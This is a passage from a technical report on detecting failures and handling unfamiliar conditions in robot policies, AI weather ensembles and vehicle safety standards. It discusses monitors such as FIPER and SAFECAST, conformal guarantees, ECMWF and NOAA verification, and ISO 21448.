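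| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

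FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 69% for the FAIL-Detect score, the best earlier method in the comparison. The perfect detection on the real tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because only ten of the rope runs failed, and a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still catch all ten about one time in 18.

The rope task also shows why some warnings can't come early. Twisting the rope around its own axis changes how it bends, but the first camera image looks normal. The problem becomes visible only after the robot puts down one end and the rope springs back.

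Römer and colleagues didn't test FIPER on new tasks or with large VLAs. They also warn that its best-performing threshold relies on successful runs following a similar timetable. A robot that grasps a block on its second attempt falls behind that timetable and may set off the alarm even though it has recovered.

### Reading failure from a policy's internal features

SAFE, a monitor from 2025, uses a small network to compute a risk score from the internal features that a VLA produces just before it outputs an action. Its developers train this network on runs that they have labelled as successes or failures.

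Park and colleagues object to how SAFE uses these labels. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, SAFE's training counts every moment of the run as a failure, including the good grasp. Their alternative requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful run by some margin, so the good grasp can keep its low score. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the failed run's scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, and the successful run's are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The highest scores differ by 0.4, which is 0.1 short of the margin, so training adds a penalty of 0.1. A further penalty encourages scores to stay high after their sharpest rise.

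The method was tested on two simulated benchmarks and a real xArm 6 robot, on both familiar and held-out tasks. Its balanced accuracy was up to 11.7% higher than that of the best competing monitor trained on labelled runs, and its alarms came close to when annotators judged that the failure had begun.

SAFE also depends on training runs that resemble the robot's later working conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) add runs in which the robot repeats the task under deliberately changed conditions, and they use these runs both to train the small network and to set its threshold. They put a plush toy next to the target, change the background or reword "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" as "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl".

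They tested SAFE and SAFECAST with two policies in simulation and two on a real Franka arm. The real tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives F1, a score that combines the number of failures caught (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed failures (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

| Policy | Always raising an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
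|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four cases, but with π0 on the real arm, both had a lower F1 score than an alarm that is always on. This is partly a flaw of F1, which doesn't count the successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone. The constant alarm's F1 of 0.73 implies that about 58% of the runs failed, and when failures are that common, a monitor can score well despite raising too many false alarms. A constant alarm is useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task. Still, a score of 0.54 is poor when most runs fail, because it means the monitor missed many failures or raised many false alarms.

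The F1 values are averages over nine threshold settings, so they don't give the false-alarm rate at any one setting. The real tests also pool new tasks with easier changes such as added clutter, and some of the runs used to set SAFECAST's threshold already contained new objects or tasks. The results therefore show that varied preparation helps, but not how well SAFECAST handles a task unlike anything in its preparation.

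Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that a monitoring network trained entirely on simulated runs, with its threshold set from real ones, detected failures better than a network trained on the smaller set of real runs. Training in simulation reduces the need for real failures, which take time and may cause damage.

### Small changes to the policy

Lee and Har's disagreement score, which compares a policy's actions with those of slightly altered versions of that policy, can also serve as a monitor. It needs no training of its own, and successful runs are enough to set its threshold.

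The tests covered 6,000 simulated runs with changed objects, positions or surroundings, but no new tasks. The monitor's average balanced accuracy was 76%, compared with 71% for the scatter among sampled actions, 71% for FIPER's entropy score and 63% for random network distillation. On average, its alarms came 56% of the way through the failed runs, although this figure leaves out groups in which a monitor caught too few failures or raised too many false alarms.

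The ranking changed on a real arm that had to put a cup in a box. The policy had learned with a green cup, and the 50 test runs used a black one. Random network distillation reached a balanced accuracy of 91%, compared with 83% for the altered weights. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity is a better sign of failure when the robot has only one task and little else changes. A simple novelty alarm may therefore be enough for a factory robot with a fixed job, but it would be a poor choice for a household robot that handles new objects every day.

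### What the guarantees cover

Most of these monitors come with a guarantee from conformal prediction. Lee and Har record the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and use the 49th-smallest as the threshold. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm.

The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, and so does one that raises an alarm at random in 5% of runs and misses 95% of failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only recognizing successes.

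A guarantee against missed failures would need failed runs. With 19 of them, a developer could set the threshold just below their lowest peak score. The chance of missing the next failure would then be at most 1 in 20, if it resembles the earlier ones. But failures are dangerous to collect, and the next one may not resemble any of those collected. SAFE learns from failures, but it too sets its threshold from successful runs, so its guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures.

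The false-alarm guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions, whereas a monitor is most useful in unfamiliar ones. FIPER's constant threshold has this guarantee. Römer and colleagues tested it at permitted false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, and the actual rate averaged 13% in tests that included changed scenes. FIPER's results in the table come from a more sensitive threshold, which has no guarantee and had a false-alarm rate of 35%.

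With only ten successful runs for calibration, as in the two real FIPER tasks, the method cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%. Developers also have to collect new calibration runs after retraining the policy.

### Failures that set off no alarm

FIPER's alarm requires both a high observation score and high entropy, which leaves a gap. If the robot sees a strange scene but all its sampled movements agree, the entropy is low and the alarm stays off.

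Römer and colleagues compared FIPER with a version that raises an alarm when either score is too high. The table shows averages over the five tasks, for thresholds that stay constant during a run and for more sensitive thresholds that change over time.

| Condition for an alarm | Threshold | Failures missed | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Constant | 41% | 13% | 45% |
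| Both scores high | Sensitive | 9% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score high | Constant | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score high | Sensitive | 0% | 95% | 2% |

With the constant threshold, requiring a warning from both scores raised the share of missed failures from 7% to 41%. This means that in roughly a third of all failures, one score gave a warning that was suppressed because the other did not. With the sensitive threshold, the increase was 9 percentage points. These figures don't separate confident errors in unfamiliar scenes from hesitation in familiar ones, so the share due to confident errors is unknown.

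Lee and Har's tests include a harder case, a group of moved-object tasks in which the scatter among sampled actions predicted failure no better than guessing. In this group, random network distillation and the entropy score each had a balanced accuracy of 50%. Lee and Har tested the two scores separately, but combining them is unlikely to produce a good alarm when each carries almost no information about failure. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIPER, because they calculated entropy from five samples, whereas FIPER used at least 30. Altering the weights raised balanced accuracy only to 61%.

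Even when a policy is confident in an error, another score can detect it. In the run where π0.5 put a bowl where the plate had been during training, the disagreement between altered versions of the policy passed the threshold before the robot put the bowl down.

Römer and colleagues suggest using the either-score version where a failure could hurt someone or break something expensive. With the constant threshold, it catches 93% of failures but also raises a false alarm in more than half of the successful runs.

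### What it costs to stop uncertain runs

Stopping doubtful runs makes the remaining ones look more reliable, but the robot also gets less work done. The next table applies FIPER's average rates to two hypothetical robots, one that succeeds in 60% of its runs without a monitor and one that succeeds in 95%.

| Success rate without a monitor | Threshold | Runs stopped | Success among the rest | Share of alarms that are false |
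|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Constant | 31% | 76% | 25% |
| 60% | Sensitive | 57% | 92% | 37% |
| 95% | Constant | 15% | 98% | 81% |
| 95% | Sensitive | 38% | 99% | 88% |

With the sensitive threshold, the weaker robot's success rate appears to improve from 60% to 92%, but it now completes only 39 of every 100 runs successfully instead of 60. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a failure would be. It probably isn't for a robot that stacks plastic cups, but it may well be for one that carries glass past children.

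For the better robot, nearly nine alarms in ten are false because it fails so rarely. A monitor therefore has to become more accurate as the policy improves, or staff will learn to ignore it. The calculation assumes that the rates are the same for both robots, but a better robot working in familiar conditions might set off fewer false alarms than the mixture of changed scenes in the FIPER tests did.

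Discarding uncertain outputs can also remove good but unusual ones. Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, trained image generators to predict their own errors and discarded the most uncertain 10% to 50% of the images. The remaining images were more realistic but less varied. Small image patches also tended to be more uncertain the rarer they were in real pictures, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.61. These image results are only indirect evidence about robots, but if a robot policy behaves similarly, a strict filter would remove some clumsy movements along with the rare grasp needed to reach a cup at the back of a shelf.

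### Asking a person

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot then does something safer. The simplest response is to stop. The robot can also ask a person for help or switch to a simpler controller, such as one that puts down whatever it is holding.

In 2023, Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan their next step. As Xu and colleagues describe it, KnowNo uses conformal prediction to turn the planner's output into a set of plausible actions, and the robot asks for help when the set is ambiguous.

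Suppose someone tells a robot to bring "the cup" when a red cup and a blue cup are on the table. The planner gives the red cup a probability of 0.48, the blue cup 0.45 and a nearby bowl 0.07. If the cut-off calculated from past cases is 0.2, both cups remain in the set and the robot asks which one to bring. If the probabilities are instead 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, only the red cup remains and the robot fetches it.

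The set contains the right action at a chosen rate, say 90%, on average over situations like those used for calibration. This guarantee is more useful than a limit on false alarms because it applies to the errors themselves. But it covers only the choice of action, so the robot can choose the right cup and still drop it. The planner can also give the wrong cup a score of 0.95, and then the robot asks nothing. The guarantee limits only how often this happens on average.

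Later work has applied the idea to the robot's movements. Lee and Har cite a 2025 method, *Ask before you act*, that uses the probabilities of a VLA's action tokens to decide when a person should intervene. Rajaprakash and colleagues propose using a monitor's alarms to call in a supervisor who can stop the robot, correct it or steer it through the difficult part. The robot's developers could then add the correction to the training data, so that the same situation sets off fewer alarms later.

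The time people have to respond to alarms limits this approach. Ten robots that each attempt 30 tasks an hour and succeed in 95% of them would raise about 113 alarms an hour with FIPER's sensitive threshold. If each alarm takes a minute to resolve, two people would be busy almost all the time, and only about 14 of the 113 alarms would involve a real problem.

A robot can usually wait safely for an answer to a planner's question because it hasn't started moving. If an alarm comes during a movement, the robot must first reach a state in which it can wait safely, so the monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the robot to get there.

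### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is usually safe for an empty robot arm. An arm holding something has to keep holding it, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its load if the stop cuts the power. Freezing in place is little safer when the arm is holding a pan of hot oil over someone's hand or has trapped a person against a wall.

A walking robot can't just freeze mid-step. As a rough model, treat it as a weight on top of a 1-metre pole. If it freezes with its weight 2 centimetres past its foot, the weight accelerates and is 20 centimetres past the foot after about a second. The robot has to take another step or lower itself to the ground within that second, so its balance controller must keep running after the alarm, even if the policy that chooses its route has stopped.

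A self-driving car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle, but pulling over can be worse, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. The safe response depends on what has happened, so a monitor that only labels a situation "unfamiliar" gives the car too little information to choose between stopping and pulling over.

A simpler backup controller can take over only in some situations. For example, one that lowers a pan to the table works only while the robot still has a firm grip and there is free space below. If the alarm comes after the pan has started to slip, the backup can't handle the situation. One remedy is to restrict the main policy to movements from which the backup could still take over, though this makes the robot somewhat slower and limits how it can move.

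### How much warning a fallback needs

The warning has to cover the wait until the monitor's next check, the time to compute the score and the time to carry out the fallback. The examples in the table are hypothetical except for the five-second connection time, which is the upper limit from the Cruise crash.

| Fallback | Time to carry it out |
|---|---|
| An arm moving at 0.5 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² | 0.1 seconds |
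| A walking robot takes a step to regain its balance | Less than 1 second |
| An arm lowers a pan by 30 cm at 0.15 m/s | 2 seconds |
| A car changes lane in 5 seconds, then brakes gently from 90 km/h at 3 m/s² | 13 seconds |
| A remote worker connects in 5 seconds and takes 10 to understand the scene | 15 seconds |

For the fastest fallbacks, such as braking, the wait for the next check can matter more than the time the fallback takes. In Lee and Har's tests, the real arm carried out 16 actions before the policy processed a new image. If the arm performs 30 actions a second, the rate at which they recorded its data, a new score comes only every 0.53 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 27 centimetres in that time and then needs only 2.5 centimetres to brake. Checking more often would help, but the policy would have to process more images. This kind of monitor therefore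 cannot replace a sensor that stops the arm on contact.

A slow fallback needs enough time between the alarm and the damage. The studies mostly report the time of the alarm as a share of the run, which doesn't show how much time was left. In a 20-second run, an alarm at 56% comes after about 11 seconds. If the cup slips at 15 seconds, the arm has about 4 seconds to put it down. If the cup slips at 10 seconds, the alarm comes too late but still counts as detecting the failure.

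Park and colleagues come closer to measuring useful warning time because they compare alarms with the moment a failure began. An alarm at that moment could still be early enough to prevent damage. A poor grip on a dish may come several seconds before the dish falls, but a collision does its damage almost as soon as it begins.

Earlier warnings usually come with more false alarms, as they did with FIPER's sensitive threshold. Römer and colleagues consider this tradeoff worthwhile in surgery or when a robot works beside people, but not in a warehouse where a misplaced parcel does no harm and someone has to check every alarm.

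These tests do not show how many accidents a monitor and its fallback would prevent together. Lee and Har computed the scores for their real robot afterwards from recorded data, and two of the five FIPER tasks used recordings from an earlier study, so in those cases the alarms never stopped a robot. A direct test would run the same tasks with and without the alarm connected to the fallback and compare the number of accidents, such as dropped cups.

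## How weather services check models and handle unusual conditions

Weather services deal with unfamiliar conditions mainly by testing models before they enter service, publishing scores and having forecasters compare several models. They can rely on these methods because forecasters usually have hours or days to compare forecasts, whereas a robot's monitor may have less than a second to react. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, requires forecasting centres to report scores for their global ensembles. Its rules for these ensembles don't set a minimum level of calibration or require a signal that a model is extrapolating.

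### Testing AIFS ENS

ECMWF put AIFS ENS into service on 1 July 2025. According to Lang and Magnusson, ECMWF trained the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and on its own operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. ECMWF's description of the current version instead gives the ERA5 period as 1979 to 2022 for both that version and the original. By either account, 2024 was the first year after the original model's training data ended.

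ECMWF's main test used 15-day forecasts started twice a day from March 2024 through February 2025. AIFS ENS scored up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble on conditions above the surface, but worse on temperature about 16 kilometres up. When checked against weather station measurements, AIFS ENS did better on temperature at all lead times and on daily rainfall during the first half of the forecast. It did worse on wind speed.

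At short lead times, AIFS ENS could look less skilful than the physics-based ensemble when ECMWF checked both against its own analyses, but the difference disappeared when it checked them against observations from weather balloons and stations. A service that used only analyses could therefore have rejected a good model. The difference may have arisen because ECMWF makes the analyses with its physics-based model, so that model's forecasts share some of their errors.

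AIFS ENS still had known faults. Beyond day 7, its forecasts were sometimes too cold over high ground and around the Red Sea. It also produced traces of rain in deserts, usually less than 0.1 millimetres in six hours, which can add up to several millimetres over a 15-day forecast. ECMWF keeps a public list, *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, which includes unphysical pressure and temperature patterns under high ground after about day 10. Such a list helps users with recurring faults, but they can't use it to tell whether today's weather is unlike the weather the model was trained on.

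ECMWF still runs its physics-based ensemble alongside its AI ensemble, AIFS ENS. When it launched AIFS ENS, ECMWF called the physics-based ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere with the rest of the Earth system.

### When the starting conditions change

AIFS ENS takes its starting conditions, called analyses, from the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system, so an upgrade to the IFS changes the network's inputs. In May 2026, ECMWF introduced IFS Cycle 50r1, which links the ocean and atmosphere more closely and represents sea ice differently. These changes improved the analyses, but version 1 of ECMWF's AI system produced worse forecasts when started from them, with errors in near-surface temperature growing by up to 20%.

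If this happens to a calibrated ensemble whose spread stays the same, and the errors follow a bell curve, its 90% intervals will cover only about 83% of outcomes.

*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF tried several ways of retraining the AI system. For version 2 of AIFS ENS, developers trained the model for 300,000 steps on the same ERA5 data as before, then fine-tuned it for 7,900 steps on analyses from 2018 to 2024. The fine-tuning data included experimental analyses from the new IFS version. ECMWF reports that starting from the new analyses no longer makes the forecasts worse.

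The experimental analyses covered only mid-May to September and December 2024, and ECMWF's scorecards for version 2 of AIFS ENS cover January to March 2026. A fault that appears only with October's sea ice might therefore not show up in either.

ECMWF switched both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026, because the old AI ensemble performed worse with the new starting conditions. According to its timeline, ECMWF announced the change in late January and planned a trial of about one working month from late March. Slides from ECMWF (2026) describe an earlier case, nicknamed "rain pox", in which its single-forecast AI model produced unphysical rain after an IFS upgrade changed the soil moisture values.

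In both cases, engineers had changed the inputs, so they knew when to check for problems and could retrain the model. An unprecedented heatwave also changes the inputs, but engineers can't schedule a month of testing before it arrives.

### NOAA's AI and hybrid ensembles

NOAA, the parent agency of the US National Weather Service, put a 31-member AI ensemble called AIGEFS into service in December 2025. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, AIGEFS uses an ensemble version of GraphCast fine-tuned on NOAA's analyses and starts from the same conditions as GEFS, the agency's physics-based ensemble. An upgrade to NOAA's analysis could therefore cause the same kind of problem as at ECMWF.

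In October 2025, NOAA (2025) described the AI ensemble as performing comparably to GEFS. But when the ensemble launched two months later, insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reported that early results showed an extra 18 to 24 hours of forecast skill, which would make a seven-day forecast about as good as a six-day one from GEFS. The two descriptions may refer to different measures, and neither shows that the ensemble is well calibrated.

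NOAA also combines the AI ensemble with 31 members of GEFS in a 62-member hybrid, HGEFS, which it says consistently outperforms both. Combining them makes the forecast range wider when the two disagree. Suppose the physics-based members average 24 °C and the AI members average 28 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. The standard deviation of all 62 members is

√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 degrees,

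where 2 is the distance from each average to the overall mean of 26 °C. If both groups averaged 26 °C, it would be only 1.5 degrees. The hybrid can therefore express some doubt about the models themselves, but it stays narrow when both make the same mistake.

The news aggregator Particle News reports that NOAA noted that the first version of its AI models had limitations in forecasting tropical cyclone intensity, and that it plans to address them. This would fit the weak cyclone winds that Chalumeau and colleagues found in FGN and GenCast. In June 2026, six months after the launch, the National Weather Service added public verification pages for the AI and hybrid models to its evaluation system (Levit, 2026, *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification*).

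### The scores that WMO requires

WMO (2023) sets out the duties of forecasting centres in its *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System*, which it updated in 2024. Centres that run global ensembles must report the accuracy of the ensemble mean, the spread and the CRPS every month. WMO also recommends reliability tables but does not require them. These tables compare stated probabilities with how often the events happened, which is the most direct check on calibration.

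The mandatory figures are enough to calculate the spread-skill ratio, which can still show some overconfidence. But centres report averages for only three regions: the tropics and the rest of each hemisphere. An ensemble that is too narrow around cyclones could therefore have a ratio close to 1 across the whole tropics.

Centres also score most variables against their own analyses, on a 1.5-degree grid. The choice of reference data can decide whether a model looks calibrated, as Wessel and colleagues found for GenCast and FGN.

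The recommended tables use moderate thresholds, so good results in them give little information about how well a model forecasts record-breaking events. The highest rain threshold is 25 millimetres in 24 hours, while Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimetres to parts of the southern Alps in April 2025. The highest temperature threshold is two standard deviations from normal, which temperatures that follow a bell curve would exceed in each direction on about one day in 44.

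A centre that doesn't meet the mandatory specifications must report this to WMO, whose governing bodies then reconsider its designation. A centre with a badly overconfident ensemble can still comply if it publishes its scores and documentation. The manual also requires the main centres to provide guidance on the strengths and limitations of their products, so a centre should explain a known weakness in extreme weather even though the scores don't measure it.

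### WMO's guidance on AI models

In June 2025, WMO's Executive Council adopted a plan to develop technical guidelines for AI prediction, and that October WMO's Congress requested a new strategy for the forecasting system that incorporates AI. WMO's *Artificial intelligence*, a page from 2026, warns that AI models may do worse in rare events or in conditions unlike their training data. It calls rigorous verification essential before operational use, but it gives no minimum standard for passing and says the methods for comparing AI with other models are still being developed.

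Developers now train models on the scores that services use to judge them, which makes the models harder to check. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (WMO, 2025) reports that more than 200 experts discussed this problem at a workshop in October 2025. ECMWF, for example, trained AIFS ENS on a version of the CRPS, the score that WMO makes mandatory. A good CRPS on new data is still an achievement, but it may not reveal faults that the score hardly penalises, such as the noise in small-scale winds.

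*WP-MIP* (2026) describes an international project to compare AI, hybrid and physics-based models. The plan includes a shared data set, checks on physical consistency and separate tests on extremes and tropical cyclones. The tests are meant to exclude data used to train the models. WMO intends the results to support future verification standards, which could include the minimum that the current rules lack.

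### The Extreme Forecast Index

Forecasters need to know whether a forecast is unusual for the place and season, because 30 millimetres of rain may be routine on one side of a mountain and exceptional on the other. ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) compares the ensemble with the model climate, a large set of forecasts that the same model makes for past dates at the same time of year. The formula is

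EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ [p − F(p)] / √(p(1 − p)) dp,

where F(p) is the share of ensemble members below the model climate's p-quantile. For p = 0.9, for example, F(p) is the share below the value that 90% of the past forecasts stay under. The square root gives extra weight to differences near the two ends of the climate.

One can also calculate the index member by member. If a member is higher than a share q of the model climate, it contributes

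(4/π) arcsin √q − 1,

and the EFI is the average of these contributions. The table gives some results for a 50-member ensemble.

| Forecast | EFI |
|---|---|
| All members at the middle of the model climate | 0 |
| All members at the 70th percentile | 0.26 |
| All members at the 99th percentile | 0.87 |
| All members above everything in the model climate | 1 |
| 10 members above everything, 40 at the middle | 0.20 |

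The last row shows a 20% chance of disaster, yet it scores lower than an unremarkable day that is certain to fall at the 70th percentile. A forecaster who looked only for high scores would miss it. ECMWF therefore publishes a second index, Shift of Tails, which focuses on the most extreme ensemble members.

Comparing a forecast with the model's own climate cancels out constant errors. If a model always makes a valley 3 degrees too cold, its past forecasts are also 3 degrees too cold, so an unusually hot day still stands out. This works only if the forecast and the climate come from the same model. Suppose 60 millimetres of rain is at the 99th percentile of an AI model's climate but at the 95th percentile for a physics-based model with a finer grid. If every AI member predicts 60 millimetres, the Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) is 0.87 with the AI model's climate and 0.71 with the physics-based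 model's climate.

The EFI signals unusual weather, which makes it useful for warnings, but it doesn't measure whether the forecast has become less reliable. It also has a maximum of 1, so it can't distinguish a forecast slightly above everything in the model climate from one far above it. If a model can't predict values beyond its training data, the index may stay low during the events people most need to know about.

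### A hurricane cone that ignores the current storm

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) draws a cone on its maps to show where the centre of a storm will probably go. Its forecasters predict the centre's position at eight times up to five days ahead, and the cone covers the area swept out by circles around those positions. In 2026, the NHC still made each circle large enough to contain two-thirds of its official forecast errors from the previous five years, according to its *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*.

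| Hours ahead | Radius in the Atlantic, 2026 | Radius in the eastern and central North Pacific, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 nautical miles (72 km) | 37 nautical miles (69 km) |
| 48 | 62 nautical miles (115 km) | 56 nautical miles (104 km) |
| 72 | 95 nautical miles (176 km) | 78 nautical miles (144 km) |
| 120 | 200 nautical miles (370 km) | 138 nautical miles (256 km) |

Every Atlantic storm in 2026 gets these same circles. The circle for three days ahead has a radius of 95 nautical miles, whether the models' predicted tracks are close together or scattered across half the Gulf of Mexico. The Atlantic cone is also about 4–8% smaller than in 2025, regardless of this season's weather.

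If position errors follow a bell curve of equal width in all directions, the chance that a storm's centre falls inside a circle of radius R is

1 − exp(−R²/2σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each direction. For the usual errors, this is two-thirds. If an unusual storm's errors are twice as large, the same circle contains its centre only 24% of the time. For a very predictable storm with errors half the usual size, the figure is 99%. The cone can be well calibrated over five years and badly wrong about the uncertainty of either storm.

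During the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center is also issuing an experimental cone made of ellipses, which uses the 90th percentile of errors in speed and, separately, of errors in direction. The center expects each ellipse to contain the storm 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error follow independent bell curves, an ellipse with those percentiles as its half-length and half-width would contain the storm only 74% of the time, and would have to be about 30% longer and wider to reach 90%. The ellipses are still sized using errors from the previous five years, so this cone doesn't widen for an unusual storm either.

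According to PreventionWeb, research shows that the public treats the cone as an area of concern and a sign to keep following the forecast. A wider cone would therefore alert more people. But both cones cover only the path of the storm's centre, so neither could have warned Acapulco that Hurricane Otis would strengthen so quickly.

### What forecasters can add

According to the WMO, human experts are responsible for evaluating AI forecasts, interpreting their uncertainty and turning them into warnings. In practice, these experts compare models, decide when to depart from them and choose how to describe the remaining uncertainty.

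Lang and Magnusson describe two cases from April 2025 that show how much the comparison can help. In one, a heatwave in France, ECMWF's two ensembles agreed until about seven days ahead, when AIFS ENS began to predict higher temperatures than the physics-based ensemble. AIFS ENS was closer to what happened, and the physics-based ensemble's temperatures were too low even one day ahead. A forecaster who saw both would have known that greater heat was possible, but couldn't have told from the disagreement alone which ensemble was right.

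Before Storm Hans, both ensembles gave early signs of extreme rain in the Alps, but both underestimated the highest amounts, AIFS ENS apparently by more. Forecasters needed to know how much the rain on a single mountain slope can exceed the grid-cell average, which neither ensemble provided.

Forecasters can also tell the public when the models disagree. Suppose the physics-based ensemble gives a 5% chance of temperatures above 40 °C and the AI ensemble gives 25%. A forecaster who trusts them equally could announce a 15% chance and add that confidence is low because the models disagree. A hospital that prepares whenever the risk exceeds 10% can then act, knowing that the figure may change, whereas a forecast of "temperatures near 37 °C" would leave out the risk.

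Overriding a model is riskier, because most forecasts don't need correcting. Suppose 50 of 1,000 forecasts are badly wrong. A forecaster who corrects half of them but also spoils 5% of the good ones fixes 25 and damages about 48. This is worthwhile only if fixing a bad forecast prevents about twice as much harm as spoiling a good one causes. That may well be true for hurricane warnings, but probably not for tomorrow's temperature in an ordinary week.

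The evidence that forecasters catch model errors is mixed. Forecasters predicted Hurricane Otis's winds better than nearly all the models did, but at Grand Forks they were slow to revise their predicted flood crest. We can't tell from two disasters how often forecasters prevent one by correcting a forecast, because those corrections are rarely investigated.

WMO is supporting a project in Malawi in which forecasters run an AI model themselves, compare it with their existing forecasts and assess its value for early warnings. To find out whether the forecasters catch errors, a service would have to store both the raw ensemble probability and the probability the forecaster issued, including on days without a warning. It could then compare the Brier scores of the two and separately check the days when the forecaster changed the probability by a large amount.

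## How robot and vehicle safety standards handle unfamiliar conditions

A moving robot or driverless car has no time to compare several models, so safety engineers try to settle in advance where it may operate. The developer declares the conditions of use, shows that the machine is safe in them, and makes sure it can leave them safely. Most standards and laws for robots and vehicles follow some version of this approach. They seldom address whether a learned model is calibrated or whether it can recognise a scene unlike its training data.

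### An ODD for a warehouse robot

The declared conditions form the operational design domain (ODD). For a driverless car, an ODD covers the weather, place and time of day, and the kinds of road and traffic that must be present or absent. The table shows part of an invented ODD for a robot that carries pallets through a warehouse at up to 1.5 metres per second.

| Condition | Limit | How the robot can check it |
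|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry concrete | Wheel slip, once it is already on a wet patch |
| Slope | Up to 3% | Tilt sensor |
| Lighting | At least 100 lux | Light sensor |
| Load | Up to 500 kg | Scale in the lifting fork |
| People | Trained staff only | It can't, so the warehouse locks its doors |

On a dry floor, the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared and needs 0.56 metres to stop from full speed. If a laser scanner triggers the brakes when something comes within 1 metre, the robot stops before reaching it. On a wet floor, where braking reaches only 0.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it would hit an object 1 metre away at 1.1 metres per second.

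The robot's operational design domain excludes wet floors, but the roof may still leak, and the robot can detect the water only when its wheels slip. Its designers therefore have to extend the scanner's stopping zone to more than 2.25 metres or keep the robot's speed below 1 metre per second. Both figures ignore reaction time, so the real limits would be stricter.

A machine that leaves its operational design domain (ODD) has to stay safe outside it for a while. For example, a car that has to change lanes before stopping may spend several seconds in fog that its ODD excludes. If the car asks for remote help, too few workers may be available, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut.

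### Inside the ODD but unlike the training data

People define an operational design domain (ODD) by conditions they can describe and measure, such as rain, speed and lighting. A neural network's training data have no boundary in those terms, so a robot can be inside its ODD and still encounter inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a warehouse starts to receive pallets wrapped in mirror-like film. The floor, slope, lighting and load are all within their limits, but no training image contained a reflection of an aisle, and the network may treat the film as free space.

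A condition can also be familiar to a car's network but outside the car's operational design domain (ODD). For example, a company may train the network on thousands of snowy streets but exclude snow from the ODD because the brakes are not good enough. When it snows, the car has to stop driving, although the network's predictions may be reliable.

A program that checks the conditions listed in the operational design domain (ODD) and a novelty score computed from camera images can't replace each other. After an accident involving reflective packaging, a warehouse could add "no reflective packaging" to the list, but that covers only a problem somebody has already noticed. The software in the Tempe crash failed to handle a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and limits on weather, speed and lighting would not have excluded that situation.

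Testing can't cover every combination of conditions. An operational design domain (ODD) with ten conditions, each at three levels, has 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. Running 5,000 tests, each in a different combination, would cover about 8% of the total. Each combination also contains countless different scenes.

### Cars that fail without a fault

ISO 26262, an older standard for car electronics, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and bug-free software misidentify a white trailer as bright sky. It applies where safety depends on how sensors and algorithms interpret the surroundings, from emergency braking to fully driverless cars.

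ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can deal with a known hazard by redesigning the car or narrowing the conditions in which it is designed to drive (its operational design domain). They search for unknown hazards through test drives and simulations, and have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A standard statistical estimate, the Good–Turing formula, shows how much may remain. It puts the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at

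f₁/N,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and N is the number of observations. Suppose that a company drives 10,000 test hours, treats each hour as one observation, and meets 40 kinds of hazardous situation exactly once. The chance of meeting a new kind in the next hour is then about 0.4%. A fleet of 500 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have about 20 such encounters daily. The estimate also assumes that the fleet drives in the same conditions as the test cars.

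ISO extended both standards to AI in 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its contents include deriving safety requirements to manage uncertainty, defining the input space more precisely, and monitoring safety after sale. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements because the uses vary so much and the technology is changing so quickly, so each project needs its own assurance argument. One carmaker might promise that its 95% regions for pedestrians' positions contain the true position 95% of the time, while another might rely on a second sensor.

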